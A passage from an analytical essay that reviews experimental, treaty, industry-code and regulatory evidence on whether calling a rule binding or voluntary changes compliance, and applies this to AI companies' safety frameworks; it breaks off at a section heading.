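Of all the experiments on contracts, this one comes closest to testing a non-binding label. The announcement weakened the clause but left some of its influence intact. An employee might still feel obligated by a signature, worry about their reputation with a former employer, or suspect that the employer will sue anyway and they will have to pay a lawyer even though the law is on their side. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it measured what people expected to do rather than what they did.

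*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) builds on work that includes an earlier survey of 11,500 people in the American labor force. The survey found the same pattern in employees' accounts of past decisions. Even in states that do not enforce noncompetes, employees who had one often cited it as an important reason for declining a competitor's offer. Because a survey can't rule out that employees who sign noncompetes differ from those who don't, Cowgill and colleagues assigned the clauses at random.

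### A promise, a reminder and a release

The experiment took place in 2023 with two investment firms. Firm A sent job offers to 13,851 freelance recruiters, at either $25 or $60 an hour. The first task was to review eight résumés, for at most one hour's pay. One group's contract had no noncompete clause. A second group's contract had one on page 7, which the email didn't mention. A third group's contract had the clause on page 1, and these recruiters were told about it in the email and had to sign for it separately. The clause barred recruiters from working for competitors anywhere in the United States for six months, across industries from finance to healthcare.

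Firm A had agreed never to enforce the clause, so breaking it carried no legal risk, and any effect had to come from what the recruiters believed or felt about it. About 26 days after a recruiter finished the task, the competing Firm B offered similar work. About four weeks later, Firm A sent a reminder of the obligations in its contract, and two days after that Firm B wrote again to say it was still interested.

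| Share of all invited recruiters who | No noncompete | Clause on page 7 | Clause on page 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Firm A's contract | 15% | 1.6 points lower (weak evidence) | 2.3 points lower |
| Worked with Firm B before the reminder | 9% | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Worked with Firm B after the reminder | 5% | 2.6 points lower | 1.8 points lower |

The shares are small because most of the invited recruiters never worked for Firm A, so they never heard from Firm B. After the reminder, the clause reduced moves to Firm B by a relative 52 percent when it was on page 7 and 36 percent when it was on page 1.

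Before the reminder, the clause had no measurable effect, even on recruiters who had seen it on the first page and signed it separately. This is hard to reconcile with a strong and steady sense of obligation, which should have been present from signing. A panel of experts who forecast the results had expected the prominent clause to deter people from the start. Behavior changed when Firm A sent a message showing that it still cared about the contract. Recruiters may have forgotten the clause until then, or they may have remembered it but taken Firm A's silence to mean that nobody would enforce it.

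Many recruiters had never known about the noncompete clause. Half of those who opened the contract with the clause on page 7 spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. Cowgill and colleagues also analyzed 314 recruiters who signed without viewing page 7. Those whose contract contained the clause first learned of it from the reminder. They were 12 percentage points less likely to work with Firm B afterward than similar recruiters without a noncompete, 38 percent of whom did so. Because they had never knowingly made the promise, fear of enforcement explains their caution better than loyalty to their word.

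The prominent clause also changed who signed. It reduced signing by 15 percent and deterred people from accepting the job as much as a pay cut of about $12 an hour would. Yet the people who signed it were more willing to work for the competitor afterward than those who had signed the hidden version. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that the people willing to sign a clause they had plainly seen were disproportionately those who did not believe anyone would enforce it. The ten-firm example left out this selection effect because every firm in it had the same view of the penalty. When members differ in how seriously they take a threat, stressing that a code is binding could drive away the cautious ones and keep the sceptics.

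Cowgill and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how much the clause deterred recruiters between states that enforce noncompetes and states that don't. If recruiters were responding to the law itself, the clause should have deterred them more in the states that enforce it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because every contract named Florida as the governing law and the place for any lawsuit. A recruiter in California who read that far could reasonably have worried about a Florida court.

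Every contract also included a promise to keep Firm A's information confidential, and nobody would enforce that promise either. Recruiters could easily have done Firm B's task by passing on the résumés from Firm A, but only about 4 percent of those who had completed Firm A's task did so. The experts had expected much more leaking. Because all the groups made this promise, the experiment does not show whether it caused their restraint.

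In the last phase, Firm A released randomly chosen workers from their noncompetes before the six months were up. The released workers were 20 percent more likely to apply for a job with a competitor than those still waiting for release. Telling workers that their promise no longer bound them changed their behavior, even though nobody's real legal risk had changed. This is a seriously flawed test of a non-binding label, however, because a release withdraws the request along with the obligation, whereas a company that calls its safety framework voluntary still says it will follow the framework. The 20 percent figure therefore probably overstates the effect that a change of label alone would have had in that setting.

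### From recruiters to AI companies

The people in these contract experiments were often wrong about the law, and much of the effect of telling them the truth came from correcting that mistake. An AI company's lawyers know which of its commitments a court would enforce, so adding "voluntary" to its safety policy gives its executives no new information. The effect through beliefs about the law, which Furth-Matzkin found, as did Prescott and Starr, should therefore be much smaller for executives. If customers or journalists mistake a company's commitment for a legal duty, though, the label might change how they judge a breach, and the company may care about that.

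The label could also affect the company's own employees. An engineer who skips a required safety test is disobeying an employer, which has consequences whether or not the company publicly calls its policy voluntary. But an engineer who objects to a rushed release has a weaker argument if a manager can point to a sentence saying that the framework does not bind the company. None of the experiments here measured either effect, and none concerned an AI norm.

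The low stakes in these experiments are another problem. The imaginary tenants were deciding about a $400 television, and the recruiters about a few hours of freelance work. Felt obligation might grow with the stakes, as it would if people valued a promise at a fixed share of their earnings. It might instead be roughly constant, in which case it would matter when the sacrifice is small but be negligible compared with the cost of delaying a major model. The 10 percent and 120 percent estimates come from two different games, so they can't show which is right.

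None of these experiments varied only the stated status of a rule. To do that with an AI safety rule, a researcher would need nearly 400 participants in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 percent compliance under one wording and 50 percent under the other, at the usual significance level. Only about a dozen companies have frontier safety frameworks, so the participants would have to be individuals, perhaps engineers and managers from those companies. The researcher would then still have to argue that a company behaves like the people who work there.

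## Comparisons across many treaties and industry codes

Researchers compare existing binding and non-binding agreements because they can't assign governments to them at random. Unlike most experiments, these comparisons study states and companies with a lot at stake. But the parties chose which agreements to join and often helped write them, so those that comply well may have been planning to do the same anyway.

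### Who signs Article VIII

A country that accepts Article VIII of the treaty governing the International Monetary Fund promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Members decide when to accept. The IMF doesn't directly reward those that do or punish those that don't, but a country that has accepted cannot formally withdraw.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used yearly data on up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had signed a legal commitment not to restrict payments did so in 350 of 1,354 observations (26 percent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76 percent) for countries that had not signed. This gap of 50 percentage points does not by itself show how much the commitment changed countries' behavior.

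Much of the change came before the signature, however. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with payment restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. The IMF usually encourages members to remove their restrictions before it urges them to sign. Long before then, countries that later signed had also been less likely to restrict payments than countries that never signed. Because of this selection effect, the same governments might have had almost as good a record if they had signed a non-binding declaration instead.

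The political scientist Beth Simmons had already tried to remove this effect by controlling for economic growth, reserves and other measurable differences. She estimated that signing still made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein objected that some causes can't be measured. For example, a government that believes in open markets is more likely to sign, and it is also more likely to leave payments unrestricted whether or not it signs.

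Von Stein's statistical model therefore estimates together which countries sign and which restrict payments, and allows the unmeasured causes of the two to be related. These causes were strongly related among signatories. The estimated effect of signing fell to about 13 points for a country one year past its last restriction, and to close to zero for countries that had gone longer without one. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

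Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Usually only governments that expect to comply will sign, but some will later be tempted to break the promise, and having signed gives them more to lose. Even the improvement before signing could be an effect of the treaty, if governments lifted restrictions to join with a clean record. They also showed that correcting for selection lowered the estimate in von Stein's own model only from 16.4 to 12.9 points. The rest of the difference from Simmons's original figure came from other choices, such as how the model handled time.

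They then matched signatories with non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often in the previous four years and were similar in many other ways. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1). Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, and about a third of the signatories had no suitable match. Still, this estimate seems more persuasive to me because it depends less on assumptions about how unobserved causes are distributed.

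Either way, the dispute is about the effect of a legal promise compared with no promise. Nobody offered these countries a non-binding version of Article VIII, so the data cannot show how they would have treated one.

### Non-binding agreements that ask for more

States sometimes make both binding and non-binding commitments on the same environmental problem. In 1988, European states signed a binding protocol that froze their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain, at 1987 levels. A smaller group also made a non-binding pledge to cut these emissions by 30 percent. A country in that group that cut emissions by only 10 percent would have broken the pledge but more than met the treaty's requirement. A comparison of compliance would therefore favor the treaty, even if the country made the cut only because of the pledge.

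This was one of 14 case studies in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), a book from a project by Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff. The researchers traced how governments put their commitments into practice and judged what would probably have happened without them. Raustiala reports that the states in the smaller group probably cut emissions more than they would have without the pledge, but admits that this depends heavily on guesses about what they would have done otherwise. According to *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (1997), a commentary from the same project, Norway joined the pledge under pressure from Nordic neighbors that were especially vulnerable to acid rain. Selection is therefore also a concern, because that pressure might have led Norway to cut emissions without any pledge.

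The project's other main example is the North Sea. Countries around it made binding agreements on marine pollution but also issued non-binding declarations with much more ambitious targets, stated as percentage cuts in major pollutants. Senior politicians reviewed progress. Raustiala judges the declarations fairly effective, and governments later turned some of the commitments in them into binding rules. He attributes much of the success to clear targets and regular review, which a treaty could have had too.

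States could still evade the declarations. The costly limits on nutrient pollution applied only to water flowing into "sensitive" areas. Britain declared that its North Sea coast had no such areas, while Norway's parliament classified the whole Norwegian coastline as sensitive. States could have evaded a treaty with the same wording in the same way.

Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared efforts to protect the North Sea, reduce air pollution and limit fisheries subsidies. They confirmed that states agree to ambitious norms more easily when the norms are non-binding. The main reason was that non-binding instruments are more flexible, rather than that states could avoid ratification or were unconcerned about the cost of complying.

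*Commitment and Compliance* (2000), edited by Dinah Shelton, came out of a broader project by the American Society of International Law. Its case studies cover human rights, the environment, trade and finance, and arms control. In a later summary of the field, Shelton writes that compliance with non-binding norms is sometimes extremely good. Some evidence suggests that when states have a real choice between binding and non-binding texts, they comply less with the non-binding ones but put more demanding content into them, so the total effect may still be larger. This is the trade-off between compliance and depth again, though case studies can't show how often it favors the non-binding text.

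Tveit and Tørstad (2023), in *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions*, compared changes in air pollution emissions under the 1988 protocol and under an EU directive. The protocol appeared to reduce emissions, but they found that the overlapping EU rules were responsible. They call the protocol "soft" because it relies on managing compliance rather than enforcing it, even though it is a binding treaty. Their result therefore supports enforcement but does not directly test the effect of legal status. Several of the states that made the 30 percent pledge were also subject to EU rules, so estimates of the pledge's effect could also include the effect of those rules.

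### Water quality under 24 river agreements

*Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019) comes closer to comparing legal forms directly. It studies 15 binding and 9 non-binding agreements on European rivers that flow from one country into another, and measures organic pollution, mostly from sewage and industry, at monitoring stations within five kilometers of a border. The main analysis, which covers 1990 to 2007, compares each stretch of river with itself over time. It also removes trends that all the rivers shared, because European rivers were getting cleaner even where no agreement existed.

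Binding agreements improved water quality. They reduced organic pollution by an estimate of about 26 percent, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. Non-binding agreements had no detectable effect, with a margin of error from about 9 percent less pollution to 11 percent more. They could therefore have had a small benefit, but probably not as large as the average for binding agreements.

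Köppel and Sprinz then separated legal form from content. They scored each agreement on precision, including how much it required, and on delegation, meaning its provisions for monitoring and settling disputes.

| Type of agreement | Estimated fall in organic pollution | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, high precision and delegation | 30% | Yes |
| Binding, low precision and delegation | 17% | Only in some versions of the analysis |
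| Non-binding, high precision and delegation | 12% | No |
| Non-binding, low precision and delegation | 4% | No |

The order of the rows suggests that legal form and content both matter. The most useful comparison is between the first and third rows, since both types of agreement are precise and have monitoring, but the estimates are so uncertain that the difference could well be due to chance. When the researchers accounted for new water treatment plants, the results changed, and precise binding agreements appeared to make pollution much worse. They attribute this to missing data, which removed nearly half of their observations.

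Comparing a river with itself over time controls for permanent differences between countries, but not for a change of government that leads to both a treaty and a new sewage plant. Von Stein raised the same objection in another setting. Binding agreements also often need a parliament's approval and can become domestic law that courts enforce, so even a perfect version of this study would measure the combined effect of these legal features rather than the effect of the word "binding" alone.

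Other studies disagree with one another. Köppel and Sprinz cite work by Breitmeier, Underdal and Young that found compliance at best slightly higher under binding rules, while non-binding agreements did better at solving problems. Lawrence and Wong (2017), in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, call the evidence on legal form equivocal. They also report that precise obligations tend to go with stronger compliance, and an AI norm can be precise without being binding.

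### Bank capital and money laundering

Some non-binding standards have spread across most of the world because other institutions attached consequences to them. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and financial regulators, agreed in 1988 that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. The committee's decisions have no legal force, but its members wrote the standard into their own laws and regulations, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of it.

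A bank in one of these countries that falls below the minimum has to answer to its national regulator, which enforces the rule as ordinary law. Countries outside the committee had a commercial reason to adopt the standard, since foreign regulators and lenders were more likely to trust banks that met it. The committee also reviews its members' rules and publishes grades. In 2014 it graded the EU "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept some of the exceptions behind that grade, so peer review has limits when the member under review is powerful.

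Shelton describes Daniel Ho's study of 107 countries, which found that those implementing the Basel accord were richer, more democratic and less corrupt than those that did not. Democracy was the strongest predictor of implementation. Countries like these might well have supervised their banks more strictly even without the accord.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, issues recommendations against money laundering that are also non-binding. Experts from other countries evaluate whether each country has suitable laws and uses them. The FATF then publishes lists of countries with serious deficiencies, and banks elsewhere treat customers in those countries as a higher risk. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The recommendations'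 non-binding status matters little to a government facing that loss.

Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that blacklisting countries significantly increased the number with laws against financing terrorism. Passing a law doesn't ensure that firms comply, though. In a field experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, many firms offered to set up shell companies without the proper customer identification that international standards require.

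These two cases show that a norm can be non-binding between states and still carry penalties under domestic law or in the market. They don't show that calling a norm non-binding is harmless, because there is no comparable standard that was binding from the start to measure them against. An AI testing standard could spread in the same way, but only if regulators copied it into law or large customers refused to buy from companies that ignored it.

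### Chemical companies that promised to do better

Industry codes usually lack a domestic regulator that turns them into law. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, about five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association made committing to principles and practices on health, safety and the environment a condition of membership, but in the early years it neither required outside verification nor expelled companies for poor performance.

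*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, so a simple comparison of emissions would have been biased against the program, the reverse of the bias in the Article VIII data. King and Lenox therefore compared improvement over time, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

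Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which covers 1988 to 2001. They tried more directly to correct for which companies joined, and estimate that participating companies' plants emitted 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. This may be because membership protected companies from criticism and so reduced the pressure on them to improve.

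Responsible Care suggests that firmer wording alone isn't enough. Its members were told that participation was compulsory, but the program produced no better results than having no code at all. It had nobody who checked compliance and could impose a penalty. The study can't show whether members would have done even worse under a code described as optional.

*Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) combined the results of earlier studies covering more than 30,000 firms. Overall, participants did not improve their environmental performance more than non-participants, so the chemical industry was not unusual. This average mixes strict programs with ones that require little or nothing, which makes it a poor predictor for any particular code, but it is evidence against assuming that joining a program makes companies improve.

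Companies may also suffer little when they break a voluntary promise. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets and another 320 stopped reporting on them. Share prices, the tone of media coverage and environmental ratings did not change significantly after the failures, although companies had received better coverage and ratings when they announced the targets. In terms of the compliance inequality, joining had a value and *R*, the expected loss of reputation, was close to zero. If outsiders barely notice a missed target, calling it a "commitment" rather than a "goal" can hardly affect the company's reputation.

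### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which companies follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. Their sample was American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an Environmental Protection Agency policy, companies that find, report and correct their own violations can receive lower penalties. Short and Toffel treated a facility's use of this policy as a commitment to regulate itself, then examined whether its compliance with the law improved.

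Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record, which most need to change, were less likely to follow through.

The finding about threats resembles crowding out, but it could equally be a selection effect. More of the companies that volunteer without a threat probably wanted to improve already, while a threat brings in reluctant ones. The study doesn't support removing the penalties, because every facility in it was subject to a binding law throughout.

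The finding on surveillance raises a similar doubt, since regulators choose whom to inspect. But they have reason to watch the worst performers most closely, which would tend to make surveillance look less useful than it is. So the result is fairly good evidence that inspection helps voluntary commitments work. An AI company's safety framework is comparable only where a regulator can inspect the company under some other law. A framework that no outsider can check is closer to Responsible Care in its early years.

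## Rules that changed from voluntary to binding

When a government turns a voluntary rule into law, the subject of the rule and most of the companies it covers stay the same. Comparing the companies' conduct before and after therefore shows the effect of legal status better than comparing two unrelated treaties. But other things usually change too, as they did with the human rights covenant, and companies that expect the law may comply early.

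### A contact for people who find security flaws

A vulnerability disclosure policy tells people who find a security flaw, such as one that lets strangers watch through a baby monitor, whom to contact and how the company will handle their report. The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018), a set of 13 voluntary guidelines, said that every company providing internet-connected devices "shall" publish a contact as part of such a policy, and that companies should act on reports "in a timely manner". Inside Global Tech's *The UK publishes a final version of its Code of Practice* (2018) notes that the government had used "must" in the draft but softened it to "shall" or "should" in the final version.

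Less than seven months later, in May 2019, the government consulted on making the first three guidelines compulsory. DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) confirmed that the government would regulate, and noted that over 90 percent of 331 manufacturers reviewed in 2018 had no adequate disclosure programme. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and the requirements took effect on April 29, 2024. Manufacturers had about five years' warning, so some of the progress under the voluntary code may have been preparation for the law.

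The law is more precise than the code. A manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state when people who report one will receive an acknowledgement and updates. Importers and retailers also have duties. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) lists the maximum penalty as £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, surveys each year whether manufacturers of popular devices around the world have a disclosure policy. The share that had one rose from 9.7 percent in 2018 to 27.1 percent in 2022. The table shows the last survey before the law took effect and the two after it.

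| Survey | Manufacturers | Any disclosure policy | Policy that also gives response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 446 | 107 (24%) | 42 (9%) |
| 2024 | 458 | 163 (36%) | 97 (21%) |
| 2025 | 491 | 199 (41%) | 136 (28%) |

Adoption rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and about 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025, so at first sight the law made no difference to the pace. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) also reports no acceleration and projects that full adoption will take until about 2040.

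However, the researchers greatly enlarged the sample in 2023, adding lesser-known brands that lowered the average. The 2023 and 2024 samples are much more alike, and adoption rose by 11.6 points between them, the largest yearly increase in the series. The next increase was 4.9 points. This pattern would fit a single push around the time the law took effect, but one unusual year is weak evidence.

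The last column of the table is more persuasive. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of manufacturers with any policy rose by 92, and the number whose policy also gave response times rose by 94. Nearly all the net growth therefore came from policies that gave response times, which the law requires and the code's guideline did not. Some companies cite the law on their websites. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) found that the watchmaker Casio, which had no reporting channel in 2023, had since added a reporting page with the law named in its title.

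Manufacturers based in Europe, including Britain, changed most in the law's first year. The share with a policy rose from 19 to 40 percent, compared with 29 to 38 percent in North America and 25 to 34 percent in Asia. The surveys of shops are less clear, because the total gain was larger in American shops than in British ones, although the United States has no equivalent law. The share of popular manufacturers with a policy rose from 56 percent in 2023 to 69 percent in 2024 and 87 percent in 2025 in the same three British shops, and from 38 to 45 to 78 percent in three American shops.

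American shops are a poor control group. Some of their gain probably comes from the survey's method. In 2025, the researchers looked at no more than 15 manufacturers per shop, which cut Walmart's sample from 29 to 15 and may have left out lesser-known brands. The British law could also have raised the American figures, because a company that writes a policy for its British customers will often publish the same one everywhere.

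Makers of devices for businesses are another possible comparison, because techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026) notes that the law leaves out some of their products. In a small sample of these companies, 42 of 48 already had a policy in 2023, and 44 did a year later. They reached nearly full adoption while the rule was voluntary, possibly because business customers ask more questions about security than consumers do.

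### Policies on paper and a regulator without fines

The rule is meant to do more than make companies publish policies. Casio's new page linked to a form that nobody outside the company could open. The barbecue company Weber, which seems to have adopted its policy because of the law, answered only 33 percent of reports within the times recommended by HackerOne, the service that handles them. The fitness company Peloton answered 11 percent within those times. Both companies pass the survey's test, so the increase in policies overstates the improvement in how companies treat reports.

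The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), has relied mainly on advice and checks. Its *Delivery Report 2025/26* describes more than 100 product assessments, checks on more than 200 disclosure policies, and support for companies that needed to correct something. OPSS publishes details of its formal enforcement actions and lists none under the device security law between October 2025 and March 2026.

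Actual fines therefore probably caused little of the change, though the risk of being fined might have caused much of it. Retailers may also have helped enforce the rules, since they now have legal duties of their own. By 2025, every popular manufacturer sampled at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, compared with 9 of 15 at Amazon UK.

Some companies avoided the new duties by withdrawing products or features. Hoover announced that it would block new users from one of its apps on the day the law took effect, and manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that they might sell non-compliant stock outside Britain. A survey of products still on sale would miss these responses. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) reports that the government was still collecting companies' experiences for its interim review of the law in August 2026.

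### Permits for factories in the EU

The EU's rules on industrial pollution are a different case, because the rule that became binding was addressed to officials. A 1996 directive required large factories and power stations to have permits based on the "best available techniques", meaning the most effective methods of preventing pollution that an industry could reasonably afford. The Commission published reference documents describing these techniques and the emissions they achieved. National authorities had to take the documents into account but could set looser limits. When the Commission proposed a reform in 2007, it complained that many permits departed from the documents with little or no justification.

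The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 made the conclusions of these documents the required reference for permits. Authorities can still allow higher emissions, but only if the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting the conclusions disproportionate to the environmental benefit, and they must give their reasons. This resembles comply or explain, except that the law limits which explanations are acceptable.

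Permits were binding on factories under both directives, so a factory that exceeded its limits broke the law both before and after the reform. The reform reduced the freedom of the officials who set those limits. Any effect on pollution would have to come from stricter permits rather than from factories taking the same permit more seriously.

The Commission concluded in its 2020 evaluation that the 2010 directive had helped reduce industrial air pollution, but the results for water were less clear. This is weak evidence about the effect of making rules binding, because emissions were already falling, coal plants were closing, and the directive also required regular site inspections and set tighter minimum standards for large combustion plants.

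A better test would use the different dates when the conclusions became binding in each industry. The conclusions for glass and steel appeared in 2012 and those for large combustion plants in 2017, and existing plants had four years to comply. If binding status matters, pollution should fall faster in each industry around its own deadline. But the Commission often updated the techniques at the same time, so a researcher would have to separate the effects of stricter content and stronger legal force.

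### Online platforms that promised less

The EU's code on disinformation is a test of whether stronger legal consequences drive adopters away. Online platforms first signed it in 2018, and a stronger version followed in 2022. It covers topics such as political advertising, cooperation with fact-checkers and researchers' access to data. Twitter, now X, withdrew in May 2023.

On February 13, 2025, the European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the disinformation code as an official code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The change took effect on July 1. According to the Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports*, the signatories had requested the change.

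Joining the code is still voluntary, but the Commission now uses it as a benchmark when judging whether very large platforms meet their legal duty to reduce risks to society. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that a platform that declines a commitment must show that its own measures work at least as well. Signing also became riskier, because the act requires yearly independent audits of whether platforms keep their commitments under such codes.

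Before the change, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok submitted new lists of commitments, which the Commission published on January 22, 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counted how many commitments platforms had dropped since 2022.

| Topic | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
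| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools and information for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Monitoring, transparency website and task force | 365 | 313 | −14% |
| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

The platforms mostly kept their promises to attend meetings and file reports. The number of commitments fell by 44 percent, excluding the last topic in the table.

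This is roughly what the ten-firm example predicts, since firms that join a non-binding code and then break it have a reason to leave once breaking it has worse consequences. Several evaluations suggest that the platforms had not been keeping all their promises. *But did they really?*, a study of their reports from early 2023, found only partial compliance. For the first half of 2024, the European Digital Media Observatory rated only Google's support for fact-checking "high", according to Pulse-Z's *From Promises to PR*. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network complains in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms are formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years.

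If so, conduct probably changed less than the loss of 269 commitments suggests. A platform that drops a promise it never kept commits to less of the code but still does as much for fact-checkers as before, and its remaining promises may match its conduct more closely.

The platforms also had reasons to promise less besides the code's new legal status. Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme about two weeks before the new lists appeared, amid a wider political turn against content moderation in the United States. Google had already said that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU because of a separate law. Democracy Reporting International reports that all the platforms dropped the code's commitment on data access for researchers, but the Digital Services Act itself gives researchers some rights to data, so part of what they dropped was still a legal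 duty.

The timing of X's departure weakens it as evidence. X left two years before the code's status changed and soon after Elon Musk had bought the company and cut back its moderation. The European Commission's *First results published under revised Code of Conduct* shows that X also remained a signatory of the EU's code on illegal hate speech, which came under the same act in 2025. That code covers content that is already illegal, so signing it probably adds less to a platform's existing obligations.

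It is still unclear whether the platforms keep their remaining promises better than before. Their first reports under the new status cover July to December 2025, but the companies write these reports themselves, and earlier reports often lacked usable data.

### Compulsory rules and optional promises

Adoption rose when the British rules gained legal force and fell when the disinformation code did. A manufacturer must comply with the British law to sell devices there, while a platform can decline a commitment in the disinformation code and defend some other measure to the Commission. The EU's code of practice for AI gives companies a similar choice, so the disinformation code is the closer precedent for it.

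The disinformation case also helps to separate the label from the consequences. The code was officially voluntary both before and after July 2025, so a change of label cannot explain why platforms cut their commitments by almost a third. If legal status caused the cut, it did so through audits and the risk of penalties. (Pulse-Z told its readers that the code would become "legally binding", so the official label may not have reached everyone.)

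In Britain, the label and the penalties changed together, and the rule also became more precise, which alone could explain some of the improvement. In 2025, ten manufacturers that already had a disclosure policy added the response times that the law requires. They had already accepted the principle and may only have needed a clear description of a good policy, which a voluntary code could also have provided. But another 20 went from having no policy to having one with response times. Most of them had probably had years to follow the voluntary code, so clearer wording is a less convincing explanation for their change.

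## Rules stated at two strengths at the same time

The British device rules became binding over several years, and many other things could have changed manufacturers' habits in that time. Documents that contain both strong and weak rules avoid this problem, as do rules that bind one group and only advise another. But someone still chose which rules or groups got the strong version, usually for a reason.

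### "Soll" and "sollte" in German boardrooms

The German Corporate Governance Code covers how listed companies should run their boards, pay their executives and inform shareholders. A government-appointed commission writes it, using two strengths of wording. As v. Werder's edition of the *Deutscher Corporate Governance Kodex* (2012) explains, recommendations contain the word "soll", usually translated as "shall". Under the comply-or-explain rule, companies must declare every year whether they follow the recommendations and explain any departures. Suggestions use weaker words such as "sollte" ("should"), and a company can ignore them without telling anyone.

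The recommendations are non-binding, but section 161 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires companies to disclose whether they follow them.

Large companies say they follow nearly all the recommendations. In surveys by the business school HHL Leipzig, companies in the DAX, the main index of large German companies, followed 97.5 percent of them in 2016 (Börsen-Zeitung, *Ruhe vor dem Sturm*, 2017) and almost 98 percent in 2018 (Börsen-Zeitung, *Aufsichtsrat noch Problemzone für Unternehmen*, 2018). The figures for the MDAX, the next index down, were 95.6 and 96 percent. *Corporate Governance Report 2025* (Niessen-Ruenzi and v. Werder, 2025) covered 337 companies of all sizes, which on average rejected 11.5 percent of the recommendations.

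Much less is known about compliance with the suggestions, because companies don't have to report on them. Researchers usually measure compliance from the yearly declarations, as do Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Study of the German Corporate Governance Code Compliance* (2018) and Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger (2026), in *The Governance System of Germany*. The tables in the 2025 report also cover only recommendations. v. Werder, Talaulicar and Kolat (2006), in *The German Corporate Governance Code*, surveyed companies on the Frankfurt exchange about both kinds of rule and found high conformity overall, but this overall result doesn't show how far compliance with the suggestions lagged behind. These studies therefore can't reliably show the gap in compliance between "soll" and "sollte" rules over several years.

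They do show how much compliance varies when the wording stays the same. The table gives the share of companies that rejected recommendations in the 2025 report. The Prime Standard and General Standard are segments of the Frankfurt exchange, and the General Standard has lighter disclosure rules.

| Companies | Average for all recommendations | Set up a nomination committee | Limit executives to two outside supervisory board seats |
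|---|---|---|---|
| DAX (38) | 2% | 0% | 24% |
| MDAX (46) | 3% | 13% | 13% |
| SDAX, smaller companies (64) | 6% | 23% | 6% |
| Other Prime Standard (109) | 9% | 42% | 3% |
| General Standard (80) | 29% | 71% | 18% |

Every company in the table read the same "soll" and had the same duty to explain itself, but companies in the General Standard rejected recommendations about 17 times as often as those in the DAX. Part of the reason is probably that some recommendations are less useful or more inconvenient for some companies than for others. A supervisory board with three members has little use for a separate nomination committee, while the limit on outside seats is most inconvenient for DAX executives, who presumably receive the most invitations to join other boards.

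Publicity probably explains another part. Between October 2011 and February 2012, the Berlin Center of Corporate Governance wrote to 487 chairs of management and supervisory boards, and 211 replied. According to VIPsight's *BCCG measures Code climate*, 41 percent felt under pressure from the supposedly voluntary rules. They blamed the public and especially the firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, which they thought rated companies too mechanically. The Government Commission on the German Corporate Governance Code's *2012 Corporate Governance Report* (2012) notes that the chairs also criticized the risk of court challenges, so the expected legal sanction is not quite zero.

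### Weak wording for unpopular rules

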